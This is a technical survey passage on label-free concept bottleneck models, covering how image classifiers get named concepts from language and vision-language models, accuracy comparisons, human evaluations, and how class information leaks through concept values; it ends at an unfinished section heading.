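VisCoIN and ProDG explain learned concepts with pictures, which a person still has to put into words. A concept bottleneck model starts from named concepts, but someone has to annotate the images with them. Since 2023, several systems have used a pretrained language model to list concepts in words and a pretrained vision-language model or object detector to estimate which images show them. *Label-Free Concept Bottleneck Models* (Oikarinen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2023) introduced a method that many later systems build on. "Label-free" means that the method needs no concept labels, though it still needs a class label for every training image.

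### Label-free CBM in four steps

Label-free CBM starts from a trained backbone that maps an image x to d features f(x). It freezes the backbone and adds two linear layers on top.

In the first step, the researchers ask the language model GPT-3 for the most important features for recognising each class, the things most commonly seen around it, and its superclasses. For "scuba diver", the answers include "flippers" and "a diving tank". Five filters then shorten the list. For CIFAR-10, they cut 177 concepts to 142:

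| The filter removes concepts that | Examples removed | Concepts left |
|---|---|---|
| Have more than 30 characters | "white spots on the fur (in some cases)" | 174 |
| Are too similar to a class name | "a car", "animal" | 164 |
| Are too similar to another concept | "the ocean", because the list has "the sea" | 154 |
| Get low scores from CLIP even on their best-matching images | "legs", "passengers" | 147 |
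| The concept layer fails to learn (checked after step three) | "a coffee mug", "a wheel" | 142 |

The fourth filter is meant to remove concepts that the training images don't contain, but it can't distinguish these from concepts that CLIP fails to detect. CIFAR-10 has many images of horses, deer and dogs, so the filter must have removed "legs" because CLIP doesn't respond strongly to legs in such small images.

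In the second step, CLIP turns every image and every concept phrase into a list of numbers, called an embedding. The score of image i for concept j is the sum of the products of their embeddings' entries:

Pᵢⱼ = E_image(xᵢ) · E_text(tⱼ)

In the third step, a matrix W_c learns to compute concept values c = W_c f(x) from the backbone's features. Let q be the values of one concept across all training images, and p the CLIP scores for the same concept and images. Training maximises

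similarity = (q̄³ · p̄³) / (‖q̄³‖ ‖p̄³‖)

where the bar means rescaling to an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and the exponent cubes each entry. An image three standard deviations above the average counts as 27 instead of 3, so the images with the most extreme scores dominate the comparison. The loss compares patterns across images and not the values themselves, which lets the method work with backbones other than CLIP.

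The fourth step trains a linear classifier W_F on the concept values, with a penalty that is almost entirely the sum of the absolute weights. Oikarinen and colleagues set the penalty's strength so that each class keeps 25 to 35 nonzero weights. The ImageNet model has 4,505 concepts, and fewer than 1% of the weights in its last layer are nonzero.

The table compares Label-free CBM with an unrestricted network and with the same backbone followed directly by a sparse linear classifier.

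| Dataset | Unrestricted network | Sparse classifier on the features | Label-free CBM |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 88.80% | 82.96% | 86.40% |
| CUB (2011 version) | 76.70% | 75.96% | 74.31% |
| Places365 (scenes) | 48.56% | 38.46% | 43.68% |
| ImageNet | 76.13% | 74.35% | 71.95% |

These 2023 results made it the first concept bottleneck model to work at the scale of ImageNet. The five filters have almost no effect on accuracy. The CIFAR-10 model scored 86.56% without them and 86.26% with all five. But without the filters, the three largest weights for the class "automobile" belonged to "cars", "car" and "a car", which do not explain the classification.

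A readable last layer also lets people repair the model by hand. In one ImageNet example, the model misclassified a strainer as a poke bonnet, and setting the concept "a hat" to zero corrected the prediction. Oikarinen and colleagues changed weights permanently too, for instance to make "a green color" count more for grasshoppers and less for crickets. Five such edits corrected 38 predictions on the validation images and made 17 correct ones wrong. The net gain is tiny, but the edits changed only ten of the 4.5 million weights.

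The method depends on how well CLIP and the language model cover the subject. Oikarinen and colleagues recommend using human labels for medical images when such labels exist. For chest x-rays without concept labels, *Causally Reliable Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) adapts the method by using GPT-4o to list the concepts and CXR-CLIP, a version of CLIP trained on medical images, to score them. It then splits each concept's scores into two clusters to get yes-or-no labels.

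### VLG-CBM: concepts that a detector has to locate

CLIP gives one score for a whole image, and that score can be high for something the image doesn't show, as with the cat's "tail" in *CHOQOLATE*. Some concepts from language models aren't visible, such as "loud music", which Srivastava, Yan and Weng (2024), in *VLG-CBM*, found among Label-free CBM's concepts. Their system replaces CLIP's scores with labels from Grounding DINO, an object detector that takes a phrase and draws boxes around matching parts of an image.

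The detector searches each training image for the concepts that the language model listed for the image's class. A concept gets the label 1 if the detector finds it with a confidence above 0.15, and 0 otherwise. A concept with no box in any training image drops out of the list. A linear layer then learns to predict these labels from the backbone's features. Some of the training images are crops of a single box, labelled only with that box's concept.

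According to CUB's annotations, the detector found 97% of the concepts that were present, and 72% of its detections were correct. Raising the confidence threshold from 0.10 to 0.20 meant that it found 87% of the concepts present instead of 99%, but the proportion of its detections that were correct stayed at about 71%. The detector's confidence therefore hardly separates correct detections from false ones in this range.

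The labels also depend on the image's class. In a photograph of a woodpecker, the detector checks only for concepts on the woodpecker list, so any other concept gets a 0 even if it is visible. CUB's majority-vote labels have a similar flaw.

With a ResNet-18 on CUB, VLG-CBM reached 75.79%, close to the unrestricted network's 76.70%. But locating the concepts didn't make it more robust to new backgrounds. On Waterbirds, which pastes CUB birds onto scenes from Places365, both models scored 69.83%. Koh and colleagues' bottleneck models were more robust on TravelingBirds, perhaps because they trained the whole network on concepts, whereas VLG-CBM keeps its backbone frozen.

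### Discover-then-Name: learned concepts that get names afterwards

*Discover-then-Name* (Rao, Mahajan and colleagues, 2024) reverses the order by learning concepts before naming them. It learns them under constraints, as FLINT does, but then names them automatically and uses them in a bottleneck.

The concepts come from a sparse autoencoder, which rebuilds CLIP's image embedding z through a long list of concept values, most of them zero for any one image. In its simplest form,

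c = ReLU(W_e z + b)

ẑ = W_d c

where ReLU sets negative values to zero. Training minimises the difference between ẑ and z plus a sparsity penalty. Each column of W_d is the direction that one concept contributes to the embedding. Since CLIP embeds images and texts in the same space, the system can compare this direction with the embeddings of a list of words, and it names the concept after the closest one. A linear layer then predicts the class from the concept values.

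This training uses no class labels, so the same concepts can serve several tasks. Rao and colleagues show examples from ImageNet, Places365, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 for three versions of CLIP. The concept names range from "maroon" to "conversation", and the researchers judge that the names fit the images that most strongly activate each concept. But the closest word in a list may be a poor description, and these images don't show where a concept stops applying.

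The three systems impose similar requirements by different means:

| Requirement | Label-free CBM | VLG-CBM | Discover-then-Name |
|---|---|---|---|
| A name in words | Language model writes it before training | Language model writes it before training | Closest word in CLIP's space, after training |
| Visible in images | High CLIP score on some training images | At least one detected box | Learned from image embeddings |
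| Sparsity | 25 to 35 weights per class | About 5 weights per class | Few active concepts per image |
| Relevance to the class | Prompts about each class, then the last layer | Prompts about each class, then the last layer | Last layer only |

### Why meaningless concepts can classify well

In Label-free CBM and VLG-CBM, both the concept layer and the classifier are linear functions of the backbone's features. Leaving out the constants,

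class scores = W_F c = W_F (W_c f(x)) = (W_F W_c) f(x)

so the two layers together amount to one linear classifier on the features. Tapli, Bouniot and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Concept Bottleneck Models*, call this the linearity problem.

Suppose a backbone outputs two features, z₁ and z₂, and the best unrestricted classifier is

woodpecker = 2z₁ − z₂

tern = −z₁ + 3z₂

Now insert two concepts with names from Roman law, "magistrate" = z₁ + z₂ and "mancipatio" = z₁ + 2z₂. In matrix form,

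W = [2 −1; −1 3], W_c = [1 1; 1 2], W_c⁻¹ = [2 −1; −1 1]

where a semicolon starts a new row. Choosing W_F = W W_c⁻¹ = [5 −3; −5 4] gives

woodpecker = 5 × magistrate − 3 × mancipatio = 2z₁ − z₂

tern = −5 × magistrate + 4 × mancipatio = −z₁ + 3z₂

For an image with z₁ = 3 and z₂ = 1, the concept values are 4 and 5, and both versions give the woodpecker a score of 5 and the tern a score of 0. In the explanation, the woodpecker's score would come from a high value for "magistrate". Training the layers one after the other doesn't prevent this, because W_F can undo the mixing after W_c is fixed.

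The example works because there are as many independent concepts as features. Srivastava and colleagues proved what happens with fewer. They fill W_c with random numbers and ask how well a linear classifier on the k random values can imitate a target classifier with weights w on the d features. The average squared error is

error ≤ λ_max (1 − k/d) ‖w‖² if k < d

error = 0 if k ≥ d

where λ_max is the largest variance of the features in any direction. The k random rows span a random k-dimensional part of the feature space. On average, a fraction k/d of the squared length of w lies in that part, and the classifier can lose only the rest. A ResNet-50 has 2,048 features, so the 4,505 concepts of Label-free CBM on ImageNet are more than enough. Even random concepts could match the unrestricted classifier exactly, provided the last layer could use them all.

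Tapli and colleagues tested bottleneck models with irrelevant and meaningless concepts. They extracted one set of concepts from Wikipedia's page on Roman law and generated another from random letters, such as "yeoxs". On ImageNet100, a subset of ImageNet with 100 classes, linear bottleneck models were more than 85% accurate with either set. High accuracy therefore doesn't show that the concept names describe what the model uses.

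### The number of effective concepts

In the Roman-law example, each class needs both concepts. If each could use only one, the woodpecker's score would have to be a multiple of z₁ + z₂ or of z₁ + 2z₂, and neither matches 2z₁ − z₂. Srivastava and colleagues use this effect to make comparisons between bottleneck models fairer. They define the number of effective concepts, or NEC, as the average number of nonzero weights per class:

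NEC = (number of nonzero entries in W_F) / (number of classes)

They recommend comparing models at an NEC of 5, which is few enough concepts for a person to inspect. To reach it, they gradually weaken the sparsity penalty until the number of nonzero weights is close to the target, then delete the smallest weights. The table gives accuracy at an NEC of 5. The "random" model has an untrained concept layer.

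| Dataset and backbone | Random | Label-free CBM | VLG-CBM |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, CLIP ResNet-50 | 67.55% | 84.05% | 88.55% |
| CUB, CLIP ResNet-50 | 25.37% | 31.35% | 60.38% |
| CUB, ResNet-18 trained on CUB | 68.91% | 53.51% | 75.79% |
| ImageNet, ResNet-50 | 41.49% | 60.30% | 73.15% |

VLG-CBM leads in every row, and random concepts do worst in three of them. But with the ResNet-18, random concepts beat Label-free CBM by 15 points. That backbone had already learned to recognise the 200 species, so even a random mixture of its features probably carries much information about them. The random layer also had 512 units to choose from, while Oikarinen and colleagues' CUB model had 211. Leakage can still occur at a low NEC, which limits how many values each class can use but not how much information about the class each value carries.

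The NEC helps show whether a short explanation is complete. Many papers display only the five concepts that contribute most to a decision. Srivastava and colleagues tested this on CUB by deleting all but the five largest weights for each class. This changed 49% of predictions for Label-free CBM and 81% for LaBo, another system with concepts from a language model. It changed only 0.12% for VLG-CBM, which already used about five weights per class. A list of five concepts therefore leaves out much of what determines the predictions of Label-free CBM and LaBo.

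VLG-CBM also relies less on absent concepts than Label-free CBM does. On CUB, absent concepts such as "NOT long, blue-gray wings" made up 23% of Label-free CBM's top-five reasons, compared with 0.6% of VLG-CBM's. Such reasons can be true, but they apply to most birds.

### A non-linear concept layer

Tapli and colleagues compute the concept values with two linear layers and a ReLU between them, so that the concept layer and the classifier no longer multiply out to a single matrix. The new layers still learn to reproduce the scores of a vision-language model.

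With this change, the choice of concepts matters. On ImageNet100, accuracy was about 25 points lower with random strings than with relevant concepts, and it varied much more between runs. Accuracy with random strings was still around 60%, on a task with 100 classes, because a vision-language model's scores for these strings differ from image to image in ways that contain information about the class. The ReLU makes this information harder to recover but doesn't remove it.

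The change also lowers accuracy, so Tapli and colleagues add distillation, in which a "teacher" guides the training of another model. Their teacher is an unrestricted linear classifier on the same backbone, and the bottleneck's classifier learns to match its scores as well as the true labels. These are the results on ImageNet100 with a ResNet-50, where the teacher scored 91.30%:

| Concept layer | Without distillation | With distillation |
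|---|---|---|
| Linear | 87.96% | 90.37% |
| Non-linear | 82.27% | 85.56% |

The ReLU lowers accuracy by almost 6 points, and distillation recovers a little over half of that. On Places365, the model remains well below the teacher, at 35.44% against 47.33%. The teacher does not use the concepts, so training the model to imitate it may also cause class information to leak through the concept values. Tapli and colleagues say this needs further study.

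Their best ImageNet model scores 81.56%, almost 10 points more than the original Label-free CBM, but it uses a much stronger backbone. In their tests on ImageNet100, replacing the ResNet with that backbone added 6 to 8 points, depending on the vision-language model.

They also propose a way to check a set of concepts before training. For each image, they take the 100 highest concept scores, convert them into proportions and compute the entropy, much as FLINT does during training. A lower value is better, and the maximum is 4.61. The check's reliability depends on the vision-language model used. With SAIL, a recent model, relevant concepts had an entropy of 3.66 on ImageNet100 and the Roman-law terms 4.50. With CLIP, the two were nearly equal, at 4.479 and 4.480. On CUB, also with CLIP, the Roman-law terms scored slightly better than the real bird attributes (4.422 against 4.456).

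### How good the machine-made labels are

The CLIP result on CUB is not due to chance. In *Clarity*, Panousis and Marcos (2026) compared CLIP's scores for CUB's 312 attributes with the original annotations of each photograph. They report the area under the ROC curve, which is the probability that a photograph with the attribute scores higher than one without it. Random guessing gives 0.5.

| Source of the concept scores | CUB | SUN (scenes) |
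|---|---|---|
| CLIP, without training on the attributes | 0.540 | 0.748 |
| Linear layer on CLIP's image embedding, trained on the annotations | 0.882 | 0.953 |

On birds, CLIP's scores are close to guessing, and a larger CLIP model reached only 0.565. Annotation errors can't be the main reason, because the trained layer did well against the same noisy annotations. Its success also shows that CLIP's image embedding contains information about these attributes. CLIP fails at matching the image to phrases such as "underparts color orange". It does much better on SUN, whose 102 attributes describe whole scenes.

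A bottleneck model can classify birds well even when most of its active concepts are wrong. When Panousis and Marcos trained Label-free CBM with CUB's attributes as its concepts, it identified species with 70.1% accuracy, but only 17% of its active concepts were present according to the annotations. A bottleneck model trained on the annotations identified species with 61.7% accuracy, and 65% of its concepts were correct. Panousis and Marcos acknowledge that Label-free CBM was designed for large, machine-written lists of concepts, so it may do better with those. They also cite *If concept bottlenecks are the question, are foundation models the answer?* (Debole, Barbiero and colleagues, 2026) to support their view that recent models turn named concepts into features that help separate the classes but no longer match their names.

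### Sparsity and accuracy in 2026

Panousis and Marcos wanted each image to activate only a few concepts, so they added a switch for every concept. A matrix maps the image embedding to the switch settings, and training rewards correct classification with few switches on. They tried three ways of training the switches. The table shows the results on CUB with the larger CLIP model. The numbers of active concepts were calculated from the published percentages.

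| Concept scores | Active concepts per image | Species accuracy | Active concepts that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| From CLIP | 51 | 83.2% | 15% |
| From CLIP | 14 | 76.4% | 18% |
| From CLIP | 8 | 68.8% | 18% |
| Trained on annotations | 49 | 80.0% | 34% |
| Trained on annotations | 18 | 77.3% | 47% |
| Trained on annotations | 11 | 77.5% | 54% |

With CLIP's scores, cutting the number of concepts from 51 to 8 lowers accuracy by 14 points, and the remaining concepts are hardly more correct. The two example birds in the paper have 28 and 30 of the 312 attributes, so picking attributes at random would be right about 9% of the time. With trained scores, cutting the number from 49 to 11 lowers accuracy by only 2.5 points, and more of the remaining concepts are correct. A short explanation is therefore an advantage mainly when the concept labels are good.

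The most accurate model in the table has the least correct concepts, and its switches are a likely reason. Like the weights in SENN, the switches depend on the whole image, so the choice of which concepts to switch on can encode the species regardless of what the concepts are called.

Panousis and Marcos combine sparsity (the share of concepts that are off), precision (the share of active concepts that are correct) and accuracy into one score, Clarity, using the harmonic mean:

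Clarity = 3 / (1/sparsity + 1/precision + 1/accuracy)

The harmonic mean stays low if any part is low. The first model in the table scores 0.33 and the last 0.72. The formula needs annotations for each image, so it can't be used on most of the datasets for which people build label-free models.

Stammer, Rao and colleagues (2026), in *ANYBOTTLE*, a successor to Discover-then-Name, look for the smallest set of concepts that a task needs. They start with a large sparse autoencoder and a black-box teacher trained on the same backbone. In each round, they fit the teacher's outputs Y as closely as possible using the concepts chosen so far, and call the remaining error R. They then add the concept with the highest score

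sⱼ = ‖cⱼᵀR‖ / ‖cⱼ‖

where cⱼ lists the values of concept j across all images. This favours concepts that vary with whatever the current set fails to explain. To save time, the search considers only concepts active in image regions that the teacher uses and the current model neglects. In one example, the eleventh round added a toothed chain, which improved the recognition of chainsaws.

Across six image datasets, the method needed an average of 145 concepts, and its accuracy was 0.4 points below the teacher's. On five of them, it used 16 to 60 times fewer concepts than a linear classifier on the full autoencoder. The exception was a skin-lesion dataset, where the teacher was weak. On that dataset, Discover-then-Name came closer to its own unrestricted reference model but needed ten times as many concepts.

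The final classifier trains on randomly shortened lists of concepts, so it can stop as soon as it is confident. It needed two concepts to reach 90% confidence on a photograph of a gorilla, but 14 to reach 95% on a difficult photograph of a polar bear. *Matryoshka Concept Bottleneck Models* also orders concepts by usefulness, but uses a fixed number for every image.

Careful naming is practical when the set of concepts is small. An automated agent can edit images and test whether a concept responds to, say, colour or shape, instead of just taking the closest word. Stammer and colleagues still want people to check the names, and nobody has yet verified how accurate the agent is. They also warn that the bottleneck copies its teacher. If the teacher recognises a class by its background, the selected concepts will include that background. However, a person is more likely to notice this among 145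 concepts than among thousands.

### What people make of the explanations

Srivastava and colleagues chose an NEC of 5 because people can easily inspect five concepts, but they didn't test whether this is the right number. Panousis and Marcos cite a 2023 study by Ramaswamy and colleagues in which people preferred a handful of concepts per explanation. In most other tests, people judge whether concepts and explanations look reasonable, and the tests don't measure how many concepts a person can use.

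Oikarinen and colleagues had crowd workers rate all 4,505 concepts of their ImageNet model. The workers saw the ten images with the highest values for a concept and rated from 1 to 5 how well its name matched them. The average was 3.91, compared with 3.65 for units of the ordinary ResNet-50 that an automatic method had named. Four of the researchers repeated part of the test without knowing which model they were rating, and gave lower averages of 3.66 and 3.30 respectively. Unlike FLINT's survey, this one included no deliberately false descriptions, so raters may sometimes have agreed out of politeness.

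In a second test, workers compared two explanations for the same correct prediction, each a list of up to five concept names. They found Label-free CBM's explanation more reasonable than the ordinary network's in 64% of cases, or 74% after the researchers excluded workers who contradicted themselves. Making the last layer sparse had little effect on the ratings, which surprised the researchers. The top five concepts often account for 60% to 70% of a decision in the sparse model, but only a few percent in the dense one. But the workers saw only the names, so they could not tell how much of the decision the listed concepts accounted for.

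Srivastava and colleagues ran a similar comparison on 200 images, and VLG-CBM beat Label-free CBM by a small margin. The average rating was 3.33, on a scale where 3 means that both explanations are equally reasonable and 4 means that VLG-CBM's is slightly better. From the two models' accuracy at an NEC of 5, one would expect a much larger difference.

Karadag, Oklan and colleagues (2026), in *CBX-Bench*, collected 2,700 judgements, mostly from students. Participants saw an image, its true class, and the predictions and top five concepts of two systems, out of Label-free CBM, VLG-CBM and Tapli and colleagues' CBM-Suite. They chose the more useful explanation or called the two equally good or equally bad. Three people judged each of the 900 comparisons:

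| Outcome | Comparisons |
|---|---|
| All three agreed | 283 (31%) |
| Two of three agreed | 508 (56%) |
| No agreement | 109 (12%) |

If three people had picked at random between the first system, the second and a tie, all three would have agreed 11% of the time and all three would have chosen differently 22% of the time. So people do share some sense of what makes a good explanation, but only a weak one. The majority verdict was a tie in 172 comparisons.

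Karadag and colleagues use these judgements to validate a panel of five AI models that rate explanations from 1 to 9. When people preferred one system in a pair, the panel agreed 71% of the time, and 83% when the people were unanimous, compared with 50% for guessing. The published ranking of systems comes from this panel, not directly from the students.

On CUB, the panel gave VLG-CBM 0.59 out of 1, CBM-Suite 0.491 and Label-free CBM 0.486. On Places365, the three ranked in a different order, but their scores were within 0.03 of each other. The panel disagrees with people too often for such a small gap to establish a winner. CaBM, which classifies images from written captions, scored highest on CUB and ImageNet. Three of its authors also worked on the benchmark. Accuracy did not predict the ratings well. Of the five systems tested on ImageNet, V2C-CBM had the highest accuracy, at 84.1%, and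 the lowest explanation score.

The AI panel and the students judged whether explanations seemed useful, but an explanation can seem useful without accurately describing the model. Panousis and Marcos came closer to testing how people use explanations. They showed 50 participants the active concepts for 30 images, along with each concept's contribution to the answer, and asked how sure they were that the model had classified each image correctly. Average trust in a model correlated strongly with its Clarity score (0.97) and with the precision of its concepts alone (0.94). The published p-values imply that these correlations rest on only eight models, so the difference between them means little.

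Participants' trust didn't rise with the models' accuracy. The correlation was −0.47, which could easily be chance with eight models. People evidently trusted models whose concepts were correct, even though those models didn't identify the species correctly more often. Panousis and Marcos report how much participants trusted each model, but not how often that trust was justified.

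## Leakage: concept values that carry more than the concept

Leakage is information about the class or the image that a concept value carries beyond the concept it is named after. It occurs in many models. A correct concept is a good reason to trust an explanation only if its value gives the classifier no such extra information.

### A species hidden in the decimals

Suppose two species both have red wings, and a bottleneck model gives "red wing" a value of 0.91 for every bird of species A and 0.97 for every bird of species B. Both values are above 0.5, so both count as correct. But the class predictor can use

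score for B = 100 × value − 94

which is −3 for species A and 3 for species B. The sigmoid function turns these scores into probabilities of 5% and 95%. The model separates the species almost perfectly, although its explanation for both is "red wing", which they share.

If a user confirms that a bird of species A has a red wing and sets the concept value to 1, the score rises to 6. The model then changes its correct answer, "species A", to "species B", even though the user's correction was accurate.

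Such a gap can arise without joint training. If species B has brighter wings, the concept network will be more confident about them. Joint training can widen the gap, because the class loss rewards any difference that helps tell the species apart.

### Whether bottleneck models use their concepts as named

Two papers from 2021 tested this directly. In *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?*, Margeloiu, Ashman and colleagues retrained Koh and colleagues' x-ray model with only one of the ten concepts in the bottleneck. They compared it with an "oracle" that predicted the arthritis grade from the radiologists' own score for that concept.

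| Model | Grade error with one concept (range over the ten) | Grade error with all ten |
|---|---|---|
| Joint | 0.44–0.50 | 0.42 |
| Sequential | 0.56–0.76 | 0.42 |
| Independent | 0.58–0.79 | 0.44 |
| Oracle | 0.59–0.80 | 0.16 |

In the joint model, a single concept value, named after one feature of the knee, predicted the grade nearly as well as all ten values together, and much better than an oracle given the true value of that feature. The learned value must have carried other information about the grade. The sequential and independent models performed close to the oracle, and Margeloiu and colleagues concluded that independent training may be the only scheme that works as intended.

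The researchers also drew saliency maps, which mark the pixels that most affect an output. On bird photographs, the map for "wing pattern" covered the whole bird, and the maps for "leg colour" missed the leg. Independent training did not help. The researchers concluded that the concepts did not correspond to anything meaningful in the image, though they suspected that existing saliency methods may not suit bottleneck models.

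Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues (2021), in *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models*, showed that sequential training leaks too, even though its concept network is trained without class labels. Their task was to tell odd digits from even ones using only the concepts "is a 4" and "is a 5". They removed every 4 and 5 from the data, so both concept labels were always "no" and contained no information about the class. The model still reached 69% accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing.

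The predicted probability of the concept "4" depends on how far an image lies from the boundary between "4" and "not 4". A 9 may look more like a 4 than a 0 does, and so get a slightly higher probability. The class predictor learns to use these small differences.

Leakage can occur even when the concepts have no meaning. In another test, Mahinpei and colleagues split images of the digits 0, 1, 6 and 7 with random planes through pixel space and used the side each image fell on as a concept. They compared soft concepts, which can take decimal values, with hard ones, which are only yes or no.

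| Number of random concepts | Accuracy on odd or even, hard | Accuracy on odd or even, soft |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 55.8% | 59.2% |
| 10 | 73.3% | 82.7% |
| 100 | 78.3% | 92.4% |

As with the linearity problem in label-free models, high accuracy is therefore no evidence that the named concepts matter for the class.

A third test left out a concept that the class depended on. The class was "at least two of three numbers are positive", but the bottleneck had labels for only two of the numbers. Those two determine the class when they agree, which is half the time. Otherwise the class depends on the third number and can only be guessed, so the two labelled concepts allow an accuracy of 75%. A jointly trained bottleneck with just two units exceeded 90%, so its units also carried information about the third number. When a third, unlabelled unit was added, it did not reliably learn the missing concept,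 and the labelled units still carried information about it.

### Three faults with different symptoms

These experiments uncovered several problems that often occur together but are not the same.

| Fault | Example | Symptom |
|---|---|---|
| Extra class information | "Red wing" is 0.91 for one red-winged species and 0.97 for another | The value predicts the class better than the true label does |
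| Excess dependence between concepts | "Red wing" also reveals whether the belly is black | Two values predict each other better than their labels do |
| Wrong part of the image | The model infers "black tail" from the head | Covering the tail hardly changes the value |

Some dependence between predicted concepts is legitimate, because bird traits are correlated. It is a fault when the predictions depend on each other more than the labels do. A model can also use the wrong part of the image without any leakage. If it infers the tail from the head and outputs exactly 0 or 1, its values carry no extra information, but it will be wrong about a bird with an unusual tail. Conversely, a model that looks only at the wing may leak the species through the wing's shape.

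Raman, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues (2024), in *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Respect Localities?*, tested which image regions affect concept values, without using saliency maps. They blacked out one part of a bird at a time and measured how much the concept values changed. Covering the part that a concept describes changed the concept's value by 0.113 on average, compared with 0.107 for an unrelated part. In one example, the model still predicted "tail colour" after they had blacked out the tail.

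CUB's voted labels make this problem more likely, but it also appeared on COCO photographs, where the labels describe each image. Covering an object changed the value for that object's presence by 0.144, while covering something else changed the same value by 0.095.

Raman and colleagues give a bound that explains why training doesn't prevent this. Suppose a model already knows some concepts perfectly, and s facts about them each act as a clue to another concept. Each clue is wrong at most a fraction α of the time and applies to at least a fraction β of images. Then some predictor of the new concept that never looks at it has

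error ≤ α + (1 − β)ˢ

If five clues are each 95% reliable and each apply to half of the images, the bound is 0.05 + 0.03, or about 8%. Adding training images with more varied combinations of concepts weakens the clues, and in the experiments it made concept values more consistent between images with the same label. *Locality-aware Concept Bottleneck Model* (2025) instead changes the architecture so that each concept's value comes from the image regions most relevant to it.

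### Measuring the surplus

Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues (2025), in *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models*, measure the first two faults with information theory. The entropy H(y) is the uncertainty about the class y, and the mutual information I(c; y) is the amount by which knowing c reduces it. For a concept with true value cᵢ and predicted value ĉᵢ, the concepts-task leakage is

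CTLᵢ = max(0, [I(ĉᵢ; y) − I(cᵢ; y)] / H(y))

A model's score is the average over its concepts. Suppose there are four equally common species, so H(y) is 2 bits. Species A and B have red wings, and C and D do not. The true concept label narrows the four species to two, which gives 1 bit of information about the species. If the model outputs 0.91 for A, 0.97 for B and 0.05 for both C and D, its output identifies A and B exactly and gives 1.5 bits on average. The leakage for this concept is (1.5 − 1)/2 = 0.25.

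The interconcept leakage compares pairs of concepts in the same way:

ICLᵢⱼ = max(0, I(ĉᵢ; ĉⱼ) / √(H(ĉᵢ)H(ĉⱼ)) − I(cᵢ; cⱼ) / √(H(cᵢ)H(cⱼ)))

Parisini and colleagues checked both scores against behaviour under intervention. They trained a separate class predictor on the true concepts and measured how much worse the model's own predictor did when given the same true values. Two of their models show why concept accuracy can't replace this test. Both got every concept and class right on 3D Shapes, a set of computer-drawn scenes, and they differed only in the weight λ of the concept loss. When the researchers entered the true concept values, one model still got every class right, but the other got only about a third right. The second model's predicted concepts had all been correct, so the intervention had only rounded their values to 0 or 1.

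Across six artificial datasets, the concepts-task score correlated with this loss of accuracy at 0.54 to 0.84, and the interconcept score did so at 0.48 to 0.86. An older measure, the Oracle Impurity Score, is computed by training small networks to predict each concept from the values of the others. Its correlations with the loss ranged from 0.27 to 0.82, and the score was clearly above zero even for hard models, whose leakage should be negligible.

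The new scores are also incomplete. They examine concepts one at a time or in pairs, so they can miss class information that appears only when the classifier combines several values. They also miss information that bypasses the concepts. Skirzyński and colleagues found near-zero leakage in an energy-based bottleneck model, which they attribute to the model predicting the class from the image rather than from its concepts.

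### What causes leakage

Parisini and colleagues identify four causes of leakage. The first is a weak concept loss, which lets the class loss change the concept values. Raising λ, the weight on the concept loss, reduces leakage, but only down to a minimum above zero, and if λ is very high the model may fail to learn the classes.

A second cause of leakage is that a concept value can hold more information than its label. A yes-or-no label needs one bit, but a probability can hold much more. Models that pass logits to the class predictor leaked more than those that pass probabilities, and raising λ reduced their leakage less.

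Missing concepts are the third cause of leakage. When the researchers removed about a third of the concepts, leakage rose in eight of nine settings because the remaining concept values also encoded the missing information.

The last cause of leakage is a class predictor that is too simple. If the class depends on a combination of concepts that a linear layer can't express, training can store the combination in the concept values. Using too simple a predictor raised leakage in seven of nine settings. On a version of 3D Shapes with such a task, a linear predictor scored 99.8% with soft concepts and 85.4% with hard ones, because the soft values carried information beyond the named concepts.

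### Concept embedding models

The two lists of numbers that a concept embedding model computes for concept i are vectors, vᵢ⁺ for "present" and vᵢ⁻ for "absent". The model uses them to predict the probability pᵢ that the concept is present, then blends them:

vᵢ = pᵢvᵢ⁺ + (1 − pᵢ)vᵢ⁻

The class predictor receives the blended vectors of all the concepts. When a user corrects a concept, pᵢ becomes 1 or 0, which selects one of the two vectors. The training procedure makes such corrections at random so that the class predictor learns to respond to them.

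The concept loss applies only to pᵢ, so the vectors can also encode the class. Suppose the "present" vector for "red wing" is (2.0, 0.3) on species A and (2.0, 0.9) on species B. If a user confirms the red wing on a bird of species A, the class predictor receives (2.0, 0.3), and the second number still identifies the species. Unlike the correction in the example with decimals, this one does no harm, because it leaves the leaked information in place. A good response to corrections is therefore weak evidence that these models don't leak.

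Parisini and colleagues trained concept embedding models with 16 numbers per vector on three artificial datasets. If a vector represented only its yes-or-no concept, its values across the images would form two clusters. The values instead formed further groups that matched the class and the other concepts, whatever the training settings. Increasing λ removed leakage from the probabilities but made the vectors more informative about other concepts. A user who sees only the probabilities would think the model had improved. The researchers conclude that these models are not interpretable under any settings.

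Newer designs do no better at locating concepts. When Raman and colleagues covered the relevant shape in simple pictures of shapes, a plain bottleneck's concept values moved by 0.500, compared with 0.052 when they covered a different shape. For a concept embedding model, the figures were 0.380 and 0.355, so covering the wrong shape had almost as much effect as covering the right one. Raman and colleagues nevertheless suggest that concept embedding models could help, because these models were less affected by changes elsewhere in the image that had been optimised to alter a concept's value.

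### Hard concepts and independent training

The most direct remedy is to round every concept value to 0 or 1 before it reaches the class predictor. *Towards learning to explain with concept bottleneck models* (2022) used artificial data in which the concepts were unrelated to the class. Unrounded concept values still gave high accuracy, and rounding reduced it to about 50%.

Rounding also discards uncertainty about whether a concept is present, since 0.51 and 0.99 both become 1. The 2022 paper recovers some of it with Monte Carlo dropout, which repeats the prediction with random units switched off, rounds each result and averages the predictions. Rounding can't remove information that the labels themselves contain. With a hundred random yes-or-no concepts, a model still predicted whether digits were odd or even with 78% accuracy.

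Independent training leaves the concept network unchanged, so its values still differ between species. But the class predictor learns from labels of exactly 0 and 1, so it cannot learn what the difference between 0.91 and 0.97 indicates. *Concepts' Information Bottleneck Models* (Galliamov, Kazmi and colleagues, 2026) reports results on CUB that fit this account. Soft concepts had an advantage only when the class predictor trained on them. They reached 70.8% with joint training, compared with 65.0% for hard concepts, but the two were almost level with independent training, at 63.9% and 64.4%.

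So either remedy lowers accuracy by about six or seven points here. The size of the drop depends on the concept set and the predictor. In Parisini and colleagues' artificial tasks, soft models with a strong concept loss were clearly more accurate than hard ones only when the class predictor was too simple.

### Penalties for extra information

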